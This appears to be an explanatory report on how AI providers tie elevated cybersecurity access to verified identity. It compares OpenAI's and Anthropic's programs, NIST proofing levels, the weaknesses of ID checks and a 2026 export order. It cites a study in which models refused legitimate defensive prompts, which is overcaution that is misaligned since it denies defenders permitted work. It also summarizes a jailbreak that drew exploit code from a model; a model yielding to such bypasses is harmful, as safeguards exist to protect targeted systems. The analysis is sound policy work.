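# What entity should carry trust when access to AI capabilities depends on verified identity

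## What does it mean for a person, a key or a company to carry trust?

Elevated access is permission to use a stronger AI model, or the same model with fewer refusals. An AI company grants it only after checking who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the GPT and Claude models, both ran such programs for cybersecurity work in late 2026. A provider can give the permission to a named person, an account, a device, a whole company, or one compartment of a company's account. It can also attach the permission to an API key, a secret string that lets software call a model. Whichever of these the provider picks carries the trust, meaning that a request's link to it is why the model answers instead of refusing.

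The choice matters because a provider rarely sees its users. It receives a request with a credential attached and has to infer everything else about the user from its earlier records.

### Why providers look at the user as well as the request

Most safeguards on AI models act on the request. The provider trains the model to refuse dangerous questions, or runs a second program, called a classifier, that screens traffic and blocks some of it. This method is hard to apply in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Suppose a user asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws and write an exploit (working attack code) for each one. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems before a criminal does, needs the exploit to prove the flaw is real, but an intruder who has stolen the code needs the same exploit to get in.

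*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) discusses a scanning request of this sort and concludes that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone. So a provider that treats all users alike either helps the intruder or obstructs the tester. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic described its default as the cautious one. Its generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals can apply for looser settings. The US government has acted on the same worry. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved. Officials had grown concerned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could find software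 flaws in a way that hackers might exploit.

When AI models are cautious with everyone, they also refuse legitimate defenders. Some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier GPT models sometimes refused their questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt served a legitimate defensive purpose, yet the three models in the study refused 12.2% of them, and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack.

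The students couldn't fix this by explaining themselves, either. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned an authorization, such as the writer being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Those prompts may have differed in other ways too, but when the researchers reworded them to drop the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the likely cause is more durable. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who make them falsely. Anyone can type that they have permission, so for a claim of authority to count, the provider has to check it somewhere outside the conversation.

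Linder and colleagues instead want providers to ignore stated purposes and grade the technical content of requests. On their scale, a plain scan contributes minimally to an attack, a scan with exploits contributes meaningfully, and a request that also has the model find targets online and run the exploits against them hands most of the operation to the model. A provider could set a limit on this scale without knowing anything about the user, and that may be enough for many requests. But much of a penetration tester's ordinary work would exceed any such limit, just as an intruder's would. Linder and colleagues also concede that an attacker can split an operation into small requests that each look harmless. To assess those requests together, a provider needs to know which ones came from the same party, which is again a question of identity.

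OpenAI similarly argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the evidence for trusting that user and the level of access, as well as on the model. Identity checks then work alongside other safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better AI access than attackers, lists identity checks with controls on what the model will do and monitoring of how people use it.

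### Proofing, authentication and authorization

"Knowing the user" involves three tasks, and a system can do one well while failing at another. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish these tasks. NIST writes this standard mainly for federal agencies, but private companies may adopt it.

Identity proofing establishes that a person or company is who it claims to be, usually once, at the start. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the checker first singles out one individual from everyone it might be dealing with. It then confirms that the evidence, such as a passport, is genuine and belongs to the applicant. If these checks succeed, the checker opens an account and links it to one or more authenticators, which the person holds and controls. An authenticator can be a password or a hardware security key, which is a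 physical device containing a sign-in secret that nobody can copy off it.

Authentication happens at each later sign-in, when the visitor, in the words of NIST's *Glossary*, "proves possession and control of one or more authenticators" that belong to the account. This gives the service reasonable assurance only that today's visitor is the one who came before. NIST allows the account to be pseudonymous, so a service can authenticate somebody correctly for years without learning their name.

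Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated party may do. According to NIST, a system typically makes this decision automatically, using the attributes on record for that party. For elevated access, the deciding attribute is the grant, the record by which a provider gives a named party that access.

More rigorous passport checks can catch forged passports, which defeat proofing, but they don't prevent failures of authentication or authorization. Someone with a stolen password can pass authentication however carefully the provider examined the account holder's passport. If an administrator adds the wrong colleague to a privileged group, the colleague's identity and sign-in are both genuine, but the authorization is wrong.

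In NIST's guidelines, the "subject" of an identity check means a living human being, though NIST notes that a subject could also be an organization, a device or a piece of software. The guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines, or software that calls a service on someone's behalf, and a large share of AI use takes that form. The three terms still help when the subject is a company or an automated program, but NIST's detailed rules on people cannot be applied to them unchanged.

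Banks have long had to verify the identities of both people and companies, and AI providers have borrowed their vocabulary. "Know your customer", or KYC, is an identity check on a person, and "know your business", or KYB, is the same check on a company. The US banking rule, cited in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, requires a bank to have procedures that let it form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. This standard is well short of proof, and it doesn't cover what the customer wants to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to the computing power behind advanced AI, defines KYC more broadly, as verifying both the identity and the intent of clients. A passport is good evidence of a person's name but very poor evidence of their intent, so a provider that cares about intent needs other evidence,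 such as past work or professional certificates.

A company can't be checked against a photo ID, so a KYB check always relies on a person who represents it. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an applicant company supplies its legal name, address and registration number, along with details of the person applying. The provider checks that the company exists and that this person may act for it. These checks don't cover the employees who will later use the model.

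### From vetting to a request

For example, a security firm of 40 people might have six penetration testers on staff and hire an outside contractor in busy months. It might also run an automated scanner that sends the firm's own code to an AI model every night and collects the flaws the model reports. The firm wants elevated access so that the model stops refusing its testers' requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require an administrator of the firm's account to submit the application. In a firm of this size, the administrator may well be an operations manager who has never tested a system. The provider checks the company's registration and the manager's identity, reads a description of the security work, and grants the firm access.

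Nothing has changed for the testers yet, because both providers generally leave a business grant switched off until an administrator attaches it, typically to a workspace or project. Workspaces and projects sit inside the customer's top-level account, which the providers call an organization, and each has its own users, keys and settings. The manager creates a workspace for security work, switches the grant on there, and adds the six testers and the scanner.

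The next candidate is the credential that opens the workspace. A tester signs in with a password and perhaps a hardware key. The scanner cannot do that, so it may present an API key. An API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who presents it, without proof of who they are.

Finally, when a request arrives, the provider's system reads the credential, looks up the workspace behind it, finds the grant and relaxes the safeguards, without repeating the original vetting. These steps show only that somebody holds a valid credential for an approved workspace. The provider is assuming that this person is a competent tester with permission to attack the system in question. That assumption rests on a check of a different person, possibly months earlier, and on how carefully the manager has kept the list of members since.

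Now suppose the contractor copies the scanner's API key while fixing a fault in the program, and that weekend uses it to look for ways into a company that hasn't hired anyone to test it. The provider vetted the firm and its operations manager, but the contractor holds the key. The provider's log shows only the firm's workspace and the scanner's key, so the provider may suspend the firm's grant, which would cut off six testers who did nothing wrong. The contractor, whose name the provider may never have had, loses one client at most. Anthropic tries to address part of this problem by telling organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself, but this doesn't stop a copied key from working.

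The gap is narrower when an individual applies alone. On OpenAI's individual route, the applicant passes an identity check and registers a physical security key to the same account, so the person vetted, the person signing in and the person in the log should be the same. But if the applicant gives a friend the key and its PIN, the friend can sign in as the applicant.

### Six tests for a carrier of trust

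Whether a person, key, device, workspace or company makes a good carrier depends on six things, which often pull against each other.

- What the provider can verify. A government vouches for a passport and a public register for a company's existence. For a workspace called "internal security", the provider has mostly the word of the administrator who named it.

- Who answers for misuse. A person can face a ban or a prosecution, and a company can lose a contract or a lawsuit. An API key has no assets and no reputation. The provider can switch it off, and must then look for a responsible party behind it.

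- Resistance to theft and sharing. These are different problems, since a thief works against the holder and a borrower works with the holder's consent. NIST designs its levels of authentication strength against theft and says outright that very few technical controls can detect or prevent willful sharing. A carrier that does well against thieves may do badly here.

- Precision of scope. In the example firm, six employees and one program need elevated access. A grant that covers every account in the firm also reaches 34 people who have no use for it, any one of whom could lose a password.

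- Reach and speed of revocation, meaning the withdrawal of a grant or credential so that it no longer works. After the contractor's weekend the provider would like to stop one person at once. Cutting off the firm is quick but hits the testers. Cutting off the scanner's key is quick and spares them, but leaves the contractor free to come back by another route.

- Cost to legitimate users. Identity checks take time, hardware keys cost money, and a small firm may lack the paperwork that a large one keeps on file. The comparison is with what happens when nobody gets elevated access, and that has a cost of its own: every refusal that Campbell and colleagues counted fell on a defender doing permitted work.

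## What do OpenAI and Anthropic attach elevated access to?

OpenAI and Anthropic both attach elevated access to an account, which may belong to a person or an organization. OpenAI's cybersecurity program is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. In both programs, an individual can get the entry level of access by passing an identity check. For work closer to a real attack, such as writing exploits, both companies accept applications only from organizations.

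### How the programs developed

OpenAI began in April 2025 with a check that applied to developers of every kind. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, a developer had to present a government-issued ID to obtain "Verified Organization" status, which gave access to the most advanced models. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. The organization received the status, but the main evidence was one person's ID. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies.

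That statement doesn't explain the 90-day limit. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* speculates that OpenAI may have wanted to tie each developer to one client organization, which would make organizations easier to vet. The limit would also have slowed anyone who opened a new organization each time OpenAI banned the last one. It also affected honest developers. One complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the limit applied no matter how many organizations a person administered. Others in the thread had failed the identity check, which an outside company called Persona ran, and could not get a working link to try again.

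OpenAI has since tightened the rule so that a person can verify only one account or organization, and it may block people who try to verify several, according to its *API Organization Verification* as of October 2026. By then, OpenAI had also added business verification, which can include a search of official registration or tax records. Depending on the product, a customer may have to pass the business check, the identity check or both.

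OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot cybersecurity program in February, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could complete an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, while a limited set of organizations worked with OpenAI on more permissive models. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added further access levels for users willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders.

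Anthropic released its Mythos model more narrowly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that on April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos for defensive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first had one level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos. Glasswing members move into the highest tier and don't need new approval for current models, so Anthropic chose some of the organizations in that tier through its earlier selection rather than the current application.

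### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI gave Daybreak its current two levels, Blue and Red, in August 2026 (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue is for defensive work, such as analyzing malware, responding to a break-in or confirming that a patch works. It reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Red is for penetration testing and developing exploits. It reduces refusals on more of the general-purpose models and also gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

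The difference between Blue and Red is large. In August OpenAI published an internal test of how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI explained that Blue removed the separate system that screens requests, but the general model's training still led it to refuse highly dual-use work. OpenAI has since surpassed these models, but the results suggest that Blue helps with the defensive work it was designed for, while a person who wants help with offensive testing is hardly better off with it than somebody OpenAI has never checked.

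An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The applicant must register the hardware key before the identity check, and OpenAI then decides whether to approve the request. OpenAI's published steps for individuals don't include proof of security skills or experience, although it may ask any applicant about their capabilities and intended work.

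Access depends on the account as well as the person. OpenAI warns that it can suspend someone's access for turning off the required account protection, even if their identity check is still valid. Anyone who loses approval this way must verify their identity again and reapply. The protection isn't available on accounts that an employer manages, which pushes many employees toward the organization route. In autumn 2026, OpenAI also found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

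Companies go through a different process. In mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, it had four stages:

1. The company filled in an intake form.
2. Persona emailed the contact named on the form, who completed a KYB check.
3. OpenAI carried out its own review of whether the company was eligible and suitable.
4. OpenAI told the company which levels it could use, and with which users, models and accounts.

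KYB doesn't establish how a company will use its access. OpenAI says that in the third stage it considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but it doesn't publish how it weighs these factors. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

By the end of November, OpenAI had moved applications for elevated access into the product. Any employee can now start one, but an administrator still has to submit it. One approval covers the API, which software uses to call the models, and ChatGPT, including its coding agent, Codex. Governments apply through a separate route.

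Approval for Blue doesn't include Red, and approval for Red doesn't include every cybersecurity model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first because of the damage it could do if misused. An organization with Red needs another approval for this model, and by default its API requests must come from network addresses registered in advance. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also describes training that keeps the model inside the boundaries a researcher sets. This could stop the model from reaching a neighboring system by mistake during a test. It gives less protection against a user who deliberately names a target they have no right to test, so OpenAI still has to decide whom to trust.

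For three general models, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users only if their workspace or API organization also has Red approval. Two analysts with Blue access may therefore get different answers to the same request from the same model because OpenAI has approved only one of their employers for Red.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same model families, including Mythos, and differ in how much Anthropic relaxes its safeguards. An individual on a paid plan can therefore use Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity models, while OpenAI reserves its specialized ones for Red.

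The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organizations can both apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An individual shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the grant covers only that person. An organization's grant has no default limit on users. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is for smaller groups, the grant covers every user and the administrator cannot narrow it.

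Red Team Access, the middle tier, is for penetration testing, developing exploits and imitating real attackers. Only organizations can apply, and each may have up to 75 approved users. Anthropic's target for a decision is two weeks, but in early December reviews were taking longer because of high demand. The evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

- A company with its own team of testers must document its security program, for example with a current security certificate, an audit report or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its leader, and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must also show the team's competence through professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

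- A cybersecurity firm needs one recognized credential in its own name. This could be a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalog of known software flaws.

- A smaller testing firm with no such credential must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

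- A government team provides the same details about its members, authorization and competence as a company's own team, but does not have to document a wider security program.

Meeting one of these descriptions doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

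If the 40-person security firm described earlier had no accreditation and applied as a smaller testing firm, it could qualify with certificates for two of its six penetration testers. The administrator could then give access to all six. Anthropic would have some evidence about the team but might know very little about the other four testers. Instead of checking each user, Anthropic relies on the employer to vet its staff. The organization must declare that it meets certain security conditions, including background checks, company-controlled devices and accounts on the company's own domain.

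The 75-user limit makes this reliance less risky. The firm can add people later without a new application, but they must belong to the team it named when it applied. Every administrator of the account counts toward the limit, even one who never tests anything. So the organization holds the grant, but Anthropic has in effect approved a team within it.

The top tier, Specialized Access, allows up to 25 users. It is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Even an applicant that runs critical infrastructure has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

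Anthropic reviews every application for this tier in collaboration with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. It doesn't explain on the program's help pages what officials contribute or whether they can veto an applicant. In October Anthropic said it was also working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. This suggests that officials have some influence over which kinds of organization may enter, as well as over individual applications.

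In the same month, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organization down. Some are typical of an identity program, such as being unable to confirm who the organization is or finding that its main business has little to do with defense. Others concern the organization's surroundings, such as whether somebody could divert the model's capabilities to another use or compel the organization to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. A genuine company with skilled and honest testers could fail on these grounds. Checking its staff's passports would not reveal the problem, which is a reason to examine the organization even if the provider also verifies each person.

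An "organization" in these programs is an account, however, so one company may have several. A company that uses both Claude, Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic's developer console has two, and must apply separately for each even though both belong to the same legal entity. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services generally also apply to Anthropic and link their cloud account to an Anthropic organization. A customer using OpenAI's models through Amazon still needs OpenAI's approval. The cloud company may already know the customer well, but the AI company decides for itself whether to grant access and keeps its own record of the grant.

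A grant is also specific to one field. Anthropic's program changes only its safeguards on cybersecurity. Its safeguards on biology research stay in force in every tier, so a company trusted to test a power grid's security is still subject to the usual limits on questions about pathogens.

### The two programs compared

The table lists the main routes as of the end of November and the start of December 2026. On every route, a customer needs separate approval to offer the access to its own clients. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data.

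| Access | Party checked | Holder of the grant | Who may use it | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individual | The person | The person's account | That person | Specialized cyber models; reduced refusals on the newest general models |
| Daybreak Blue, organization | The company | Its workspace or API organization | Internal users and projects that the company selects | Specialized cyber models |
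| Daybreak Red | The company, with separate approval for this level | Its workspace or API organization | Internal users and projects that the company selects | Applications from individuals; GPT-6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A company with Red, with separate approval for this model | Its workspace or API organization | Internal users and projects that the company selects | Applications from individuals; organizations with Red alone |
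| Defense Access, individual | The person | The person's account | That person | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Defense Access, organization | The company and the person applying | Its Anthropic organization | No default limit on users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Red Team Access | The company, the person applying and evidence about the testers | Its Anthropic organization | Up to 75 people | Individuals; high-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
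| Specialized Access | The company and the person applying, in a review with the US government | Its Anthropic organization | Up to 25 people | Individuals; organizations with no authority to test critical systems |

The two individual routes, on which the provider checks the person who will use the model, give the least access. When the provider permits more dangerous work, it learns more about the organization, but not necessarily about the person using the model.

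### Why individuals reach only the lowest level

Neither company explains why it keeps individuals out of the higher levels. OpenAI says that Red is currently for business and enterprise organizations. It says some individuals may have Red as an exception, but doesn't explain who they are or how they got it. In October, Anthropic said that individuals could apply only for Defense Access "at this time".

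OpenAI was more open to individuals earlier in the year. In May, it set account-security rules for individual members who used its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models, so it expected some individuals to have access. In August, it introduced Blue and Red and described both as available to approved individuals and organizations. By November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, and OpenAI did not explain the change on its help pages.

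The new rule also doesn't fit well with the principles OpenAI published in April. The company wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access and to rely on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks. Being an organization is a clear criterion, but it is weak evidence that an applicant is competent or honest.

Still, there are plausible reasons for the restriction. An organization can have one employee approve a test and another carry it out, which an independent researcher working alone can't do. Providers can also examine more evidence about a company, such as registration records, audits and client contracts. If something goes wrong, a company has managers who can identify the user and contracts it doesn't want to lose. Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access fit this explanation, since several, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, presuppose an employer.

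Some individuals have better evidence than some firms. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in a firm's name as the credential for Red Team Access, but an independent researcher who has found dozens of flaws and appears in the same catalog cannot apply for the tier. If the researcher registered a company, the next credit went to that company, and it met the security conditions, it might qualify even though the researcher's skill and intentions had not changed.

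Anthropic seems wary of companies that exist mostly on paper. A firm without a recognized credential must have two certified testers and have existed for a year, so a one-person company cannot qualify this way and a new company must wait. These conditions make it harder to set up a company just to obtain access. They also exclude honest consultants who work alone, even though they may do the same penetration tests as larger firms.

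## Should trust rest on the individual person?

OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep independent researchers at the lowest level of access, however strong their record. Although only a person can decide to misuse a model, an identity check leaves out much of what a provider needs to know before it allows offensive work, above all whether anyone has authorized that work. In June 2026 the US government tried one kind of person-based trust by making access to two Anthropic models depend on each user's nationality. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, and within two weeks the government had turned to trusting employers instead.

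### The case for the individual

A person is behind every request, even an automated one, because somebody wrote the program or chose its target. If the provider knows who that person is, it can act against them without affecting anyone else. In the earlier example, if every request had needed a personal grant, the provider could have banned the contractor who copied the security firm's API key while the firm's six testers kept working.

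A personal ban also remains in force when someone changes jobs. A firm can dismiss a tester who misused a model, but the next employer may know nothing about it and add the same person to its own workspace. A provider that checks every user has a chance of noticing, even if the person has changed or faked their name. NIST describes a search that compares an applicant's face with every face in a database to find earlier enrollments under other names. NIST allows at most one false match per 1,000 searches, and a human must review any match before the service turns the applicant away. At that rate, 20,000 honest applicants would produce up to 20 false matches, which a small team could review. The provider would have to keep face data, which would reduce privacy somewhat, and its ban wouldn't stop the person from applying to a competitor unless the two companies shared records.

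Identity checks may also deter misuse, because someone who has shown a passport knows that the provider can give their name to the police. This works only if the name is really theirs.

### How reliable are an ID and a selfie?

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three levels of identity proofing. The first requires one piece of evidence, such as a photo ID, and a check of the applicant's details against a trustworthy source. Matching the applicant's face to the ID is optional. The second level requires two pieces of evidence, or one that the checker can verify cryptographically, such as a modern passport with a chip. The third requires the applicant to meet a trained agent in person and provide a fingerprint, face image or other biometric.

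An applicant who photographs one ID and takes a selfie has therefore supplied enough evidence for the first level but not the second. Anthropic's check on individuals, which requires a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, looks closer to the first level, although the checker may also consult other records. NIST designed the first level to stop mass enrollment and invented identities. It recommends stronger checks against targeted attacks, and an intruder who wants a model that writes exploits may well be willing to attempt one.

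The automated version of the check has three parts. Software checks whether the document is genuine, then compares the selfie with the photo on the document. It also looks for signs that the selfie came from a living person in front of the camera, according to *What Is IAL2?*, a guide to the US government's Login.gov service. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recently tested commercial systems for each part in a program called the Remote Identity Validation Rally.

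The document check did worst. DHS tested seven systems, and Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one met the target for catching fakes and only one, a different system, met the target for accepting genuine documents. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that the test ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, and that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. Microblink sells this technology and has advertised its own results, so it benefits if its competitors look weak, but the two accounts broadly agree.

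Even NIST's standard allows an automated document check to accept one forged document in ten and reject one genuine document in ten. If ten of 1,000 applicants had forgeries, a system at that limit would let one forger past this step and turn away 99 honest people. Other checks might catch the forger, and NIST expects services to have a way to handle honest applicants who fail, but automated document checks still make many mistakes in both directions.

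Face matching is much better. NIST allows it to accept one wrong face in 10,000 and reject one right face in 100. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But a thief who can choose among stolen IDs will pick one with a similar face, which is harder to detect. Paravision claims in a press release, *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, that its system was the only one to keep false matches below 0.01% against impostors who were demographically similar to the real owner.

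Systems also vary in how well they detect a printed photo, a mask or a screen in front of the camera. The best of 18 systems in the DHS test let none of these through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In an earlier DHS test, the worst system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median system missed 2% (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*). An attacker can also bypass the camera by feeding an AI-generated video into the data stream. NIST warns that every kind of remote check, including a live video call with a human agent, is vulnerable to this to some degree.

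The weakness in document checking matters more than the strength in face matching, because a face match compares the applicant with the photo on the ID. A forger who puts their own photo on a false ID will pass both the face match and the test for a living person. Only the document check, or a comparison with government records that include a photo, can detect the forgery.

These laboratory results don't show how many impostors hold elevated access, which also depends on how many apply and how hard they try. DHS didn't name the vendors in its document results, so readers can't tell how Persona, the company that runs OpenAI's checks, would have done. The results suggest that checking a document and a selfie stops careless impostors and makes large-scale fraud expensive, but that a determined attacker with a good forgery has a real chance of getting through.

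### What a correct identity leaves out

If an identity check works perfectly, the provider learns the applicant's name, date of birth, address and government document number, which are roughly the details that NIST tells services to collect. NIST's guidelines don't cover whether someone is entitled to a service.

For penetration testing, the main question is whether the tester has permission. It comes from the system's owner, usually through a contract that lists what the tester may attack and when. The same person can test one bank legitimately and commit a crime by trying the same thing on another bank without permission. Professional certificates don't show permission, since they are evidence of skill. An organization's grant doesn't prove permission for each test either, but an organization usually signs the contracts and can show them to the provider.

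A person's authority also changes when they change jobs. If a tester resigns, their passport and personal grant remain valid, but they lose permission to test the old employer's systems, and the provider has no reason to notice. Under an organization's grant, the administrator can remove the tester from the workspace on their last day, and has a reason to, because the tester may be leaving for a competitor. Tying trust to the individual usefully lets a ban follow them to the next job, but it lets the grant follow them too.

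Finally, an individual lacks the supervision an employer can provide, such as a colleague's approval before each test. This matters less for defensive work such as analyzing malware, where a mistake is less likely to damage someone else's systems. Giving individuals only the lowest tier is at least consistent with that difference.

These objections are reasons not to rely on the person alone, but they don't count against identifying the person within an organization that holds the grant.

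### Deemed exports

A government might care more about a person's nationality than a provider does. US export law has long treated nationality as important through its rule on deemed exports.

*§ 734.13 Export* (2025), a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, defines exports to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as sending it abroad. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip company in Texas therefore needs a license to show controlled designs to an Indian engineer if sending them to India would require one.

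Who counts as foreign depends on more than a passport. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, explain that green card holders (lawful permanent residents of the United States), refugees and people with asylum are exempt. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British, even on a visit to Germany or the United States. If someone has two foreign citizenships, the more recent one generally counts. If the answer is still unclear, BIS looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

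A person's current employer can matter more than their nationality. BIS gives the example of an Indian worker who spent three years at an organization on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties subject to special licensing rules, and now wants a job at an American company. The company needs a license only for technology that would require one for India. In a second example, an Indian worker is on sabbatical from a listed organization and will see technology that isn't controlled for India. The company still needs a license, because BIS treats a release to a current employee as a release to the employer.

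### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Project Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could have access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop chip exports to particular buyers in China.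 Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

The ordinary deemed-export rule depends on which country a person comes from, but this order treated a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer alike. It also departed from recent practice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because of their effect on business inside the United States.

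Reporters linked the order to two disputes. The first concerned SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier and one of about 150 organizations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in early June. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access over alleged ties to China, and that Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024. The concern was with its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied any ties to China. The government had not yet threatened export controls, but the episode damaged its confidence in Anthropic's ability to manage sensitive technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

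The second dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and later reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

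The government hasn't confirmed that either dispute led to the order. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon.

Neither dispute justifies a rule about nationality. An American could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreigner. The worry about SK Telecom was that its corporate group might pass the model on, and checking its employees' passports would not have addressed that.

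### Why Anthropic could not comply selectively

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Most users had never had to show Anthropic an ID. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But collecting an ID from every user wouldn't have solved the problem. An ordinary US driver's license doesn't establish citizenship, and somebody with a French passport might hold a green card, which would exempt them from the order. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status and keep that information up to date.

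Anthropic would also have needed to know who was behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that companies had built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents. When a sales program sends a request through a company's API key, Anthropic sees the company's account but not the salesperson using the program. That person could be a citizen or a foreigner on a work visa, and Anthropic would have to ask the company which.

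Employers are better placed to answer, and BIS already relies on them. Its standard conditions for a deemed-export license require applicants to record when a foreign employee gets a green card, changes visa status or leaves the company. A human resources department can do that for a few dozen people it knows.

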